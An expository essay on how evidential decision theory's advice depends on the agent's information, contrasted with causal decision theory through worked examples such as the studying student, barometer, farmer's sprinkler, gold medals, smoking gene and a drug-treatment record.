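# How evidential decision theory's advice depends on what the agent knows about its own situation

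## What does evidential decision theory say, and where does information come in?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under EDT, an agent should rank her available acts by how good she would consider the news that she had performed each one, and choose the highest-ranked act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by what they would cause. The two rankings agree in most everyday choices. After more than fifty years of argument, philosophers still disagree about which to follow when the rankings differ.

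How good a piece of news is depends on what the agent already knows, so EDT's ranking of two acts can reverse when she learns something, even if her options and tastes stay the same. Any sensible theory's advice depends on information to some extent. EDT is unusual because it also treats the agent's own act as information, and how much she learns from the act depends on what else she knows.

### Acts, outcomes and two kinds of number

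EDT is a normative theory of how an agent ought to choose, given what she thinks and wants, so people who choose otherwise do not refute it. It uses two kinds of number: *utility*, which measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and *credence*, which measures how confident she is, from 0 to 1, that something is true. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, traces the measurement of utility to a 1738 paper by Daniel Bernoulli and that of credence to a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey.

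An agent can have a credence in an event even when there are no frequencies to base it on. In Ahmed's example, the racehorse Red Cadeaux had never run in the Melbourne Cup before 2011 and had never raced against its rival Dunaden, so no record of similar events fixed its chance of winning that year. A bettor could still be 75% confident in Red Cadeaux and 25% confident in Dunaden. An option's *expected utility* is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Suppose the bettor values a winning bet on Red Cadeaux at 8, a winning bet on Dunaden at 10 (because it pays more) and a losing bet at 0. Backing Red Cadeaux then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 8 = 6, and backing Dunaden has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

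*An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, a forum post for beginners, gives two reasons to maximise expected utility. The first is that over a long run of identical and independent decisions, the average utility per decision will very probably be close to the expected utility. This is a weak reason for someone who faces a decision only once. The post puts more weight on the second reason, a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms (for instance, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z), she chooses as if she were maximising an expected utility. Anyone who can't be described that way therefore violates at least one axiom. Evidential and causal decision theorists can accept both arguments, but they disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility.

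### One student, two states of knowledge

Betting on a horse gives the bettor no evidence about which horse will win, but many other acts do give evidence about what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who argues himself out of studying because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying changes how likely he is to pass.

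EDT repairs the argument by weighting each outcome by its probability *given the act*:

V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A and E) × U(O)

Here A is an act, and each outcome O is specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. U(O) is the utility of O, and P(O | A and E) is the agent's credence in O given that she does A and that E is true. E is her *total evidence*, which is everything she knows when she chooses, including what she knows about herself.

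Suppose a student values passing at 10 and free time at 2. She thinks she will pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Passing with free time is worth 12 to her, and failing with free time is worth 2.

V(study) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(not study) = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6

She should study. Then the examiners announce that everyone will pass, including those who have not opened a book. The probability of a pass is now 1 on either act:

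V(study) = 1 × 10 = 10

V(not study) = 1 × 12 = 12

She should take the evening off, and the wasted-effort argument, which was a fallacy an hour earlier, is now good reasoning. Her tastes and options haven't changed, but adding the announcement to E changed the conditional probabilities and reversed the ranking of her options.

The standard account of how E affects the agent's credences is *conditionalization*, which Eells presents in *Rational Decision and Causality* as part of the Bayesian view of belief. When the agent learns that F is true, her new credence in any proposition is her previous credence in it given F. Many authors therefore drop E from the formula and write P(O | A), assuming that the agent's credences already reflect everything she knows. Keeping E is clumsier, but it shows where new information enters and rules out using only some of what the agent knows. A student who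 has heard the announcement, for example, cannot keep using the old 0.9 and 0.4.

### News value

V(A) is the *news value* of the act in a fairly literal sense. Suppose the student is undecided and gives equal credence to studying and not studying. Before the announcement, her prospects are worth 7.5, the average of 9 and 6. If a reliable friend told her that she was going to study, they would rise to 9, and if he told her that she was not, they would drop to 6. After the announcement, her prospects are worth 11, and the friend's report that she will study would now be mildly disappointing.

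The formula isn't specific to acts. Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, a later chapter on the theory, that one can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot affect the weather. Sunshine has a news value, computed in the same way as the news value of studying. An agent's acts differ from the weather only in that she decides which of them will be true. Jeffrey concluded that there is no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). Gallow thinks that Jeffrey was wrong, and most of the case against EDT amounts to denying Jeffrey's claim.

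The news value of a claim that doesn't specify a complete outcome also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the claim can come true in two incompatible ways, its news value is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is given that the claim is true. As Schwarz notes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, an agent who discovers that the better way is the more likely one should value the whole claim more. "I did not study" could come true with a pass or with a fail. The announcement shifted all the probability to the pass without changing the value of either outcome.

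### The causal rule

One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads, though the first toss does not affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example to motivate causal decision theory, which holds that a good decision aims to produce good results rather than signs of them.

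The cleanest way to see what this changes is to split the world in two. Let K be a full description of the facts that the act cannot affect, including facts about how the results depend on the act. Let U(A and K) be the expected utility of doing A when K is how things stand. EDT's formula can then take this form:

V(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K | A and E) × U(A and K)

CDT ranks acts by a causal expected utility, CEU for short:

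CEU(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K | E) × U(A and K)

The two formulas differ in one term, the agent's credence in K, which EDT conditions on her doing A and CDT does not. Gallow describes the switch from EDT to CDT as removing the act's merely evidential influence. The act's effects still count in full, because U(A and K) includes their value.

The student's problem fits this form. There are three possibilities for the exam: she will pass only if she studies (credence 0.5), she will pass either way (0.4), or she will fail either way (0.1). These reproduce her original probabilities, since studying leads to a pass in the first two cases and not studying leads to a pass only in the second. CDT gives studying 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and not studying 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 6. These scores match EDT's because her choice is not evidence about which possibility is true. After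 the announcement, she is certain of the second possibility, and CDT gives studying 10 and not studying 12, the same scores as EDT. The two rules can disagree only when the act is evidence about K, as in a much-debated puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

CDT requires some care over what goes into K. If the student put "I will pass" and "I will fail" there, she would give each the same weight whichever act she was considering. Not studying would then come out ahead by 2 in both cases, and she would repeat the original fallacy. Her act affects whether she passes, so passing and failing don't belong in K. EDT has no such restriction. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists this among EDT's attractions, since one can divide up the possibilities in any way that settles what the agent cares about and get the same answer, without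 first deciding what causes what. Causal theorists reply that EDT is defective because it leaves causation out.

CDT has other versions. In 1972, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each state by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, this state would obtain". The K formula is based on work by Brian Skyrms and David Lewis in the early 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions.

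### Correlations that come and go

Whether an act is evidence about some fact depends on what the agent already knows. Two things *correlate* when learning about one changes the probability of the other. This may be because one causes the other, or because they have a *common cause*, a factor that influences both although neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together, which suggests a shared source underground. Hans Reichenbach made this kind of inference precise in 1956, though it does not seem to hold without exception.

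The stock example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to a 1969 paper by Jeffrey. When the air pressure drops, the barometer falls and a storm soon follows, but the barometer does not cause the storm. In an invented set of 1,000 days, the pressure is low on 400, and the barometer gives the wrong reading one day in ten.

| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm | Chance of a storm |
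|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 360 | 288 | 80% |
| Low | High | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Normal | Low | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Normal | High | 540 | 54 | 10% |
| Unknown | Low | 420 | 294 | 70% |
| Unknown | High | 580 | 86 | 15% |

Someone who knows only the reading learns a great deal from it: the chance of a storm is 70% after a low reading and about 15% after a high one. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing. On a low-pressure day the chance is 80% whatever the needle does. The pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm. In general, C screens off A from B when, once C is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

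P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

Knowing the common cause here means being certain of it, or nearly certain. Jeffrey recognized that people often learn things without becoming certain of a definite piece of evidence. He describes meeting a slight, distinguished man on Broadway, surrounded by police and cameramen, and becoming convinced that this was Mayor Dinkins, though no particular sentence about what he had seen could account for his conviction. For such cases, Jeffrey lets the agent change her credence in a claim directly while holding fixed the probabilities of other things given that claim and given its denial.

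In the barometer example, a sailor glimpses a pressure gauge in bad light, and her credence that the pressure is low rises from 40% to 70%. A low barometer reading would now put the chance of a storm at about 77%, and a high one at about 24%, a gap nearly as wide as before her glimpse. Even if she were 99% confident that the pressure was low, the gap would still be about six percentage points. The reading stops being evidence about a storm only when she is certain of the pressure.

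A *common effect* behaves in the opposite way. It is something that either of two separate factors can cause, and learning that it happened can create a correlation between them where there was none. Suppose a simpler barometer's needle drops only if the pressure is low or its spring has snapped, and either is enough. Low pressure has a probability of 40% and a snapped spring 10%, and the two are independent. Seeing the needle down raises the probability of low pressure to 87%. If the observer then opens the case and finds the spring snapped, the probability falls back to 40%. The state of the spring is evidence about the pressure only once the observer has seen that the needle is down.

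Finally, an *intervention* sets something from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Statisticians write it do(A). If a visitor picks one of the table's 1,000 days at random and pushes the needle down with a finger, the reading no longer depends on the pressure. The probability of a storm given do(low reading) is therefore the average over all the days, 38%, compared with 70% given an ordinary low reading. CDT treats an agent's own act much as it would an intervention, leaving P(K) as it was before the act.

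An evidential agent can still distinguish pushing the needle from reading it. If she has no special reason to push it on stormy days, then given that the needle is low *and that she pushed it*, her credence in a storm is also 38%. This follows from ordinary conditional probabilities because her total evidence includes how the reading came about. If she left that out, she would get 70%, and the mistake would be in the evidence she used.

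### What an agent can learn

Four kinds of information affect EDT's advice. The simplest is information about the world outside the agent, such as the examiners' policy, the air pressure or the cause of a low reading.

The theory's advice also depends on what the agent knows about her own desires. A desire moves her to act, and whatever produced the desire may also have produced something else she cares about. If she already knows her desires, acting on them may give her no further evidence about that other thing. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as screening off, and reports a dispute over whether real agents know their own minds well enough for it to work.

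In some problems, a predictor has forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. It then matters what the agent knows about the predictor's evidence. If she knows only that the forecasts tend to be right, her act can be strong evidence about the forecast, but if she knows what the forecasts are based on, her act can be no evidence at all.

The last kind concerns the agent's place in time. Philosophers represent it with *centred worlds*, which specify how the world is and also who in it is choosing, where and when. A person might know every fact about the history of the world, including what happens to her on Monday and on Tuesday, and still wake up not knowing which of the two days it is.

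## Should a farmer who wants rain turn on the sprinkler?

Critics often object that people who follow EDT would produce signs of the things they want just to have those signs. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a forum essay defending the theory, answers this objection with a simple case. A farmer hopes it will rain on her crops today. She knows that rain is more likely on days when her lawn is wet, and that running the sprinkler will wet the lawn but not the crops. According to the critics, a farmer who follows EDT would turn on the sprinkler in the hope of rain.

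For EDT, the number that matters is P(rain | sprinkler). The story supplies two other facts:

P(rain | wet lawn) > P(rain)

P(wet lawn | sprinkler) > P(wet lawn)

The critics' conclusion follows only if evidential support is transitive, which it generally isn't. Turning on the sprinkler is evidence that the lawn will be wet, and a wet lawn is evidence of rain, but it doesn't follow that turning on the sprinkler is evidence of rain.

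### Why support does not chain

The essayist's counterexample uses a fair die. Learning that the roll was even raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3. Learning that the roll was a two makes it certain that the roll was even, but it also rules out a four.

The same thing can happen on the farm. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on 20% of days independently of the rain, and the lawn is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler runs. Out of 100 typical days, 6 have both rain and the sprinkler, 24 have only rain, 14 have only the sprinkler and 56 have neither. The lawn is wet on 44 days, and it rains on 30 of those.

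P(rain | wet lawn) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

P(rain | sprinkler) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

The farmer is right that a wet lawn raises the probability of rain, from 0.30 to 0.68, and that the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet lawn, from 0.44 to 1. But running the sprinkler leaves the probability of rain at 0.30. If rain is worth 100 to her and the water costs 5, then V(on) = 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 and V(off) = 30. Under EDT, she should therefore leave the sprinkler off.

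The wet lawn is a common effect of the rain and the sprinkler. In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014) calls the resulting pattern of dependencies "intransitive" because each cause is correlated with the effect but not with the other cause. As with the needle and the snapped spring, a farmer who sees a wet lawn should be 68% confident of rain, and should return to 30% if she then notices the sprinkler running.

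Support does chain under one condition, which is that the middle fact screens off the first from the last. If the state of the lawn screened off the sprinkler from the rain, then

P(rain | sprinkler) = P(rain | wet) × P(wet | sprinkler) + P(rain | not wet) × P(not wet | sprinkler)

and with the figures above this comes to 0.68. The condition would hold on a farm where moisture from the lawn brought the rain, however the moisture had got there. It fails on the actual farm, where it rains on 30% of the wet-lawn days when the sprinkler ran and on all of the wet-lawn days when it didn't.

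### Adding the seasons

The sprinkler example has a longer history in the study of causation. Pearl (2021) recalled using a fuller version many times, including in his books of 1988 and 2000. In that version, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement may be slippery. Because the season is a common cause of the sprinkler and the rain, the two are correlated even when nobody has looked at the ground. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) explains that a running sprinkler makes summer more probable, which makes rain less probable.

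Suppose there are two equally likely seasons. In the dry one, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.8 and it rains with probability 0.1. In the wet one, the figures are 0.1 and 0.6. Within each season, the sprinkler and the rain are independent. Over 1,000 days:

| Season | Sprinkler | Days | Days with rain | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | On | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Dry | Off | 100 | 10 | 10% |
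| Wet | On | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Wet | Off | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| Unknown | On | 450 | 70 | 16% |
| Unknown | Off | 550 | 280 | 51% |

Someone who doesn't know the season should put the chance of rain at about 16% if she sees the sprinkler on and about 51% if she sees it off. These estimates differ only because the sprinkler is evidence about the season, since 400 of the 450 days when it is on are in the dry season. Once she knows the season, seeing whether the sprinkler is on shouldn't change her estimate.

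The farmer's two facts are true on this farm too. If rain and the sprinkler are again the only things that wet the lawn, the lawn is wet on 730 days, and it rains on 350 of those. A wet lawn therefore raises the chance of rain from 35% to 48%, and the sprinkler guarantees a wet lawn. But on this farm, rain is less likely when the sprinkler is on. An evidential farmer who applied these figures to her own act would keep the sprinkler off in the hope of rain, which is the opposite mistake to the one the critics describe.

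Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, separates the two questions that someone might ask about the sprinkler. His model has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. To represent the act of turning the sprinkler on, he deletes the equation that links the sprinkler to the season and puts "sprinkler = on" in its place, leaving the other equations alone. The probability of rain is then an average over the seasons at their original weights:

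P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35

It is also 0.35 given do(sprinkler off), because the deletion blocks any inference from the sprinkler back to the season.

### What the farmer knows

Suppose the lawn on this second farm needs watering, so running the sprinkler is worth 5 to the farmer after the cost of the water, whatever the weather. Rain on the crops is still worth 100. CDT advises running the sprinkler, which scores 35 + 5 = 40, against 35 for leaving it off. EDT's advice depends on how much she knows.

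If she knows the season, there is no dispute. In the dry season, V(on) = 10 + 5 = 15 and V(off) = 10. In the wet season, V(on) = 65 and V(off) = 60. She waters the lawn in either season, and her hope of rain doesn't affect the choice.

A farmer who knows the causal structure but not the season can settle the question on the first farm. She knows that the sprinkler and the rain are independent there, so P(rain | sprinkler) is 0.3 and she has no reason to run the sprinkler for the sake of rain. On the second farm, she knows that the season influences the sprinkler, but she also needs to know whether it influences her own choice. If her choice follows the pattern in the table, then V(on) = 15.6 + 5 = 20.6 and V(off) = 50.9. EDT then recommends leaving the lawn unwatered for the sake of rain, even though she knows the sprinkler cannot prevent it. This example supports the critics much better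 than the original one, because she has made no error about causes.

But there is no obvious reason for her choice to follow that pattern. Suppose a gardener who can see the sky has been running the sprinkler, and the farmer is now choosing from a sickbed in a windowless room. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 describe what the gardener does with information that she lacks. If nothing about the season reaches her, then her choice to turn on the sprinkler is no evidence about the season, P(rain | she turns it on) is 0.35, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should water the lawn. Her choice would be evidence of a dry season only if the season affected it in some way she hasn't noticed, perhaps because dry air makes her thirsty and fond of the sound of water.

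The essayist asks how anyone knows that wet ground doesn't cause rain, and answers that people have wetted the ground and seen no more rain than usual. Suppose the farmer on the first farm has tried this herself, tossing a coin each morning for 100 mornings and running the sprinkler on heads. It rained on 15 of the 50 heads mornings and 15 of the 50 tails mornings. This small sample can't exclude a modest effect, but it gives her no reason to expect one. Her credence in rain given that she runs the sprinkler is now close to 0.3, so EDT advises her to save the water, and she can reach this conclusion without the concept of a cause.

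The coin matters because if she had run the sprinkler on the second farm whenever the lawn looked parched, her diary would look like the table above, with rain rarer after watering. *Causal Queries from Observational Data in Biological Systems via Bayesian Networks* (2018) uses the same seasonal network and concludes that existing samples cannot show what would happen if someone turned the sprinkler on regardless of season. Finding that out takes an experiment or some prior knowledge about causes.

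### The farmer who knows only two facts

The essayist's boldest claim is that a farmer who wants rain should turn on the sprinkler if she knows only that wet lawns go with rain and that sprinklers make lawns wet. Since the sprinkler guarantees a wet lawn, her best guess is that P(rain | sprinkler) equals P(rain | wet lawn).

This reasoning has some merit. If all she knows about today is that the lawn will be wet, then 0.68 is the right credence in rain, and a day when the sprinkler runs is one kind of wet-lawn day. People often estimate an unfamiliar case from the narrowest class that includes it and for which they have figures.

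But the guess depends on sprinkler days being typical of wet-lawn days, which her two facts don't support. Suppose she doesn't know how often the sprinkler ran on the first farm, where 30 of the 44 wet-lawn days had rain and 14 didn't. If it ran on 10 of the 44, all 10 could have been rainy or all 10 rainless, so P(rain | sprinkler) could be anything from 0 to 1. The typicality assumption is the screening-off condition again, and it would hold most naturally if wet ground brought rain, so the essayist has in effect given her a causal hypothesis while describing her as lacking information.

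An agent who knew only the two facts would have to spread her credence over several hypotheses. Suppose she is 90% confident that the sprinkler and the rain are independent, as on the first farm, and 10% confident that wet ground brings rain. Under the second hypothesis, it rains on 68% of wet-lawn days, whatever wetted the lawn, and never on other days. With the same overall figures for rain, sprinkler and lawn, the chance of rain under that hypothesis is 68% if she runs the sprinkler and about 20% if she doesn't. If her choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, running the sprinkler raises her credence in rain by 0.1 × 48, or 4.8 percentage points. If rain is worth 100 and the water costs 5, that increase is slightly too small to justify running the sprinkler, but it would be large enough if she were 20% confident in the second hypothesis. If she also took seriously some hypothesis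 on which sprinkler days tend to be dry, the advantage could disappear or reverse. So EDT gives no verdict on "the farmer who knows only the two facts" until someone specifies the rest of her credences. Turning the sprinkler on can be rational for a sufficiently ignorant farmer, as the essayist says, but her ignorance alone doesn't make it rational.

A commenter on the essay offers another example in support. Someone wakes in a white room with a red button, presses it out of curiosity and feels a rush of bliss. He would be reasonable to press it again, though he has no idea how it works. That seems right, but he has seen bliss follow from pressing the button. He is like the farmer who has tried the sprinkler, and he doesn't need to reason through a third thing like the lawn.

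Another commenter, a former defender of EDT, doubts that the ignorant farmer matters to the dispute, because CDT can also handle uncertainty about causes. A causal farmer who is 20% confident that wet ground brings rain will also pay 5 for the water, and for the same reason. Some of the ridicule of the evidential farmer may be hindsight from people who know that sprinklers don't bring rain, but correcting for that doesn't favour EDT over CDT. The objection worth answering is about a farmer who também knows that sprinklers don't bring rain.

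### Gold medals

Another comment under the essay supports that objection with an example. Olympic sprinters who run fast are likely to be wearing gold medals, but putting on a gold medal won't make anyone faster. The commenter argues that evidential decision theory can't represent this because it has no formal language for distinguishing deciding to wear a medal from being seen to wear one, and that it would need to borrow something like do(A) from the theory of causation.

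Pearl argues in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* that much of what people know consists of elementary facts, such as "mud does not cause rain", that the probability calculus cannot express. Probabilities for rain and mud determine how strongly the two are correlated, but not what would happen to one if someone interfered with the other. Any answer to that question is compatible with the laws of probability. Pearl borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" to say that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

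The defenders' reply treats the medal like the barometer needle that a visitor pushes down: deciding to put it on is an event too, and one can condition on it. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fast runners. Ten of the fast runners are wearing medals they have won. Another 50 people, one of them fast, have decided to put on a medal for a costume party. Then:

P(fast | medal) = 11/60 ≈ 18%

P(fast | medal and decided to put it on) = 1/50 = 2%

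P(fast) = 20/1,000 = 2%

An evidential agent who wants to be fast knows which group she would be joining. The farmer's case is the same because "the sprinkler is on" and "I turned the sprinkler on because I wanted rain" are different propositions.

The gold-medal commenter did not think this solved the problem. One can add an arbitrary decision to act as a new event and reason about it with conditional probabilities, but one then has to specify how it relates to everything else. For example, one has to specify that an arbitrary decision to run the sprinkler doesn't change the season, and that the lawn gets just as wet as it would on any other sprinkler day in that season. The commenter says that anyone who writes down sensible rules of this kind will have rewritten the standard rules for interventions in a different notation.

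That may be true, but it isn't enough to support the objection. The statistician Philip Dawid has built a formal theory of causation in this way. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes how the theory adds a "regime indicator" to the ordinary variables. The indicator has one value for a sprinkler that is merely observed and others for a sprinkler that someone has set on or off. One can then state that the rain is independent of the regime, and calculate with that statement much as with any other claim of independence. So probability with one extra variable can express the difference between seeing and doing. Pearl is still right that the independence has to come from an experiment or background knowledge, and that correlations between rain and mud don't establish it.

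This counts against the essay's wider suggestion that causation is only convenient shorthand for conditional probabilities, but not against EDT as a rule for choosing. EDT takes the agent's credences as given, wherever she got them, and she can be highly confident that her sprinkler does not affect the rain. CDT relies on her credences about causes in the same way.

### Is a decision an intervention?

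Once both sides agree that an agent can condition on her decision, they have to settle what the decision is evidence of. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the quarrel between evidential and causal theorists comes down to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. On their proposal, as Stern reports it in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent who maximises conditional expected utility will follow the causal theorist's advice if she represents herself as intervening, and the evidential theorist's if she doesn't.

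Suppose the farmer in the windowless room is 50% confident that her choice is free of the season's influence and 50% confident that it follows the pattern in the table. Suppose too that she is as likely to turn the sprinkler on in one case as in the other. Her credence in rain is then about 25% if she turns it on and 43% if she leaves it off. This gap of 18 points outweighs the benefit of 5 to the lawn, so EDT still recommends leaving the sprinkler off. It would recommend turning it on only if she were more than about 86% confident that her choice was free of the season's influence.

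Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* also gives several reasons to doubt that deliberate choices are interventions in the technical sense. Earlier causes may fully determine what an agent does, so that no part of her choice is independent of them. This is presumably true of robots, and they still face decisions. If there is some independent source of variation, it might be random electrical noise in the agent's muscles, which would count as an intervention on her arm without being anything she did.

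*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a more extreme example of what a decision can reveal. It describes an artificial agent that would take the best available action only if cosmic rays had corrupted it. If the agent takes that action, it has been corrupted and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so evidential reasoning may rank the best action below a worse one. Conditioning on the decision doesn't remove the misleading correlation, because the correlation is with the causes of the decision. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes such assumptions explicit by adding the agent's decision theory and her own model of the world to the causal diagram as variables. Anyone using the diagram must then say whether outside factors influence these variables.

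Even an agent who is certain that she is intervening can find that her choice is evidence about something it doesn't affect. Schwarz credits this point to Stern, and his numbers can be applied to the farm. Suppose the farmer doesn't know which of two regions she lives in. In one, the chance of rain is 0.9, and so is the chance that she freely decides to water. In the other, both chances are 0.1. Within each region, her decision and the rain are independent. If she begins with equal credence in the two regions, deciding to water should make her 90% confident that she is in the first. Her credence in rain then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Conditional expected utility therefore recommends watering to get rain, although she is certain that watering doesn't affect it. CDT's formula weights the regions by her credence before the act, so it gives rain a probability of 0.5 whether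 or not she waters. Schwarz concludes that causal theorists should keep that formula and can do without interventions.

News about the common effect can also make the farmer's choice evidence about rain, even if she knows exactly how sprinklers, lawns and rain are connected. Stern observes in *The Chances of Choices* that treating a choice as an intervention doesn't guarantee that it is independent of everything it fails to affect if the agent has "exotic evidence", which is evidence about something causally downstream. Suppose that on the first farm, where the season plays no part, a perfectly reliable source tells the farmer in the morning that her lawn will be wet tonight. If she leaves the sprinkler off, it must rain. If she runs it, the chance of rain is only 30%. This is so even if she lets a coin decide. With rain worth 100 and watering worth 5, V(off) = 100 and V(on) = 35, so EDT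 recommends leaving the sprinkler off. If she was 20% confident before the news that she would run it, CDT holds her credence in rain at 68% on either act and recommends watering, by 73 to 68.

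## Can statistics about other people tell an agent what its own act indicates?

The farmer could keep a diary of her own sprinkler, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug usually has to rely on what happened to other people. That record can mislead her because any patient belongs to many groups, and outcomes differ between them. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, for example, belongs to three groups with different death rates. The question of which group to go by is the *reference-class problem*. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, identifies it in disputes ranging from toxic torts to drug smuggling. If no principle favours one classification over another, a litigant can choose whichever group gives the statistic he wants.

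An EDT agent who is considering an act A can be misled by statistics about everyone who has done A. People who throw away working televisions are probably richer, on average, than people who keep theirs, but nobody should throw out a television in the hope of being rich. As with the gold medals, someone who does it because she read the statistic is not a typical member of the group.

It helps to split the population into types, such as rich and poor, and write c for a type:

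P(O | A) = the sum, over all c, of P(O | A and c) × P(c | A)

In a record of other people, P(O | A and c) is how often people of type c got outcome O after doing A, and P(c | A) is the share of type c among the people who did A. An agent can often apply the outcome rates for each type to her own case, but she can apply the shares only if her act comes about in the way that theirs did. Using the shares without asking how people got into the record is a form of *selection bias*, and some defenders of EDT think most of the standard counterexamples depend on this bias.

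### A correlation that its users would destroy

In one of those counterexamples, a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so an EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene seems required to abstain, even if she would enjoy smoking.

Suppose everyone in a town follows EDT, nobody knows who has the gene, and everyone abstains after reading the national statistics. Nobody there smokes, so the town has no correlation between smoking and the gene. The national figures must come from people who choose on other grounds or who already know whether they have the gene, so the townspeople have no reason to count themselves among those people. But if they consider only one another, smoking is no longer evidence of having the gene, so their reason to abstain disappears and they should all smoke.

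This is a good reason to reject the national figure, but it doesn't show that smoking would be no evidence at all in the town. A commenter on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* notes that the more someone wants to smoke, the less likely she is to be swayed by such reasoning. Suppose 20% of the townspeople have the gene, and that they lapse five times as often as the others. The probability that a townsperson who lapses has the gene is then

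(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%

and this is true however rare the lapses are. If both groups lapsed equally often, it would be 20%.

If nobody ever lapsed, the probability of having the gene given that one smokes would be undefined, because the usual definition divides by the probability of smoking, which would be zero. Commenters on *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, a forum post defending EDT, discuss adding a little random noise to the agent's acts and letting it shrink to zero. The answer can depend on how one adds the noise, though one commenter thinks this unlikely. In this town, the limit is 56% or 20%, depending on who is more prone to lapse.

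### Sicker patients get the drug

Medicine has a more ordinary version of the problem. Another commenter on the sprinkler essay points out that sensible doctors give a drug mostly to patients who are already very ill. Patients who take the drug may then die more often than patients who don't, even if it helps them, and the commenter says that this happens with HIV drugs. An invented record of 2,000 patients shows how:

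| Illness | Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Severe | None | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Mild | Drug | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Mild | None | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All | Drug | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| All | None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The drug lowers the death rate among both the severely ill and the mildly ill. The treated patients still die more often overall, because 80% of them were severely ill to begin with, compared with 20% of the untreated.

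Suppose that a doctor cares only about whether her next patient survives, and that the patient is otherwise like the patients in the record. If she can see how ill the patient is, she can ignore the totals, and EDT recommends the drug because the death rate is lower with it at both levels of illness (40% rather than 60%, and 5% rather than 10%).

Now suppose her examination can't reveal the severity, but she knows that the earlier doctors could see it and chose accordingly. Half of all the patients in the record were severely ill, so she starts with a credence of 50% that this one is. As with the farmer in the windowless room, her choice is no evidence about the hidden factor, so her credence in severe illness stays at 50% whichever way she decides:

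P(death | she prescribes) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%

P(death | she does not) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 35%

EDT again tells her to prescribe. She has taken the death rates from the record and weighted them by her own confidence that this patient is severely ill. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) similarly distinguishes the weights for estimating a treatment's average effect in a population from the weights for one particular patient. If this patient had cycled to the clinic, the doctor might be only 10% confident of severe illness, and the chance of death would be 8.5% with the drug and 15% without it.

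Evidential decision theory recommends the drug whatever her credence that the patient is severely ill, provided that the credence is the same whether or not she prescribes it. The advice would change only if her choice were strong evidence about the illness, and nothing in the case suggests that it is. If not prescribing left her 40% confident that the patient was severely ill, for example, prescribing would have to leave her more than 71% confident for the advice to reverse.

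A doctor who has seen only the last two rows of the table is in a harder position. If she treats her patient as a typical member of whichever group he joins, the figures are 33% and 20%, and EDT tells her to withhold the drug. One commenter on the sprinkler essay agrees that a doctor who had lost all her medical knowledge and then read a single study of this kind would be right not to prescribe. A further study showing that the treated patients were sicker would rightly change her mind.

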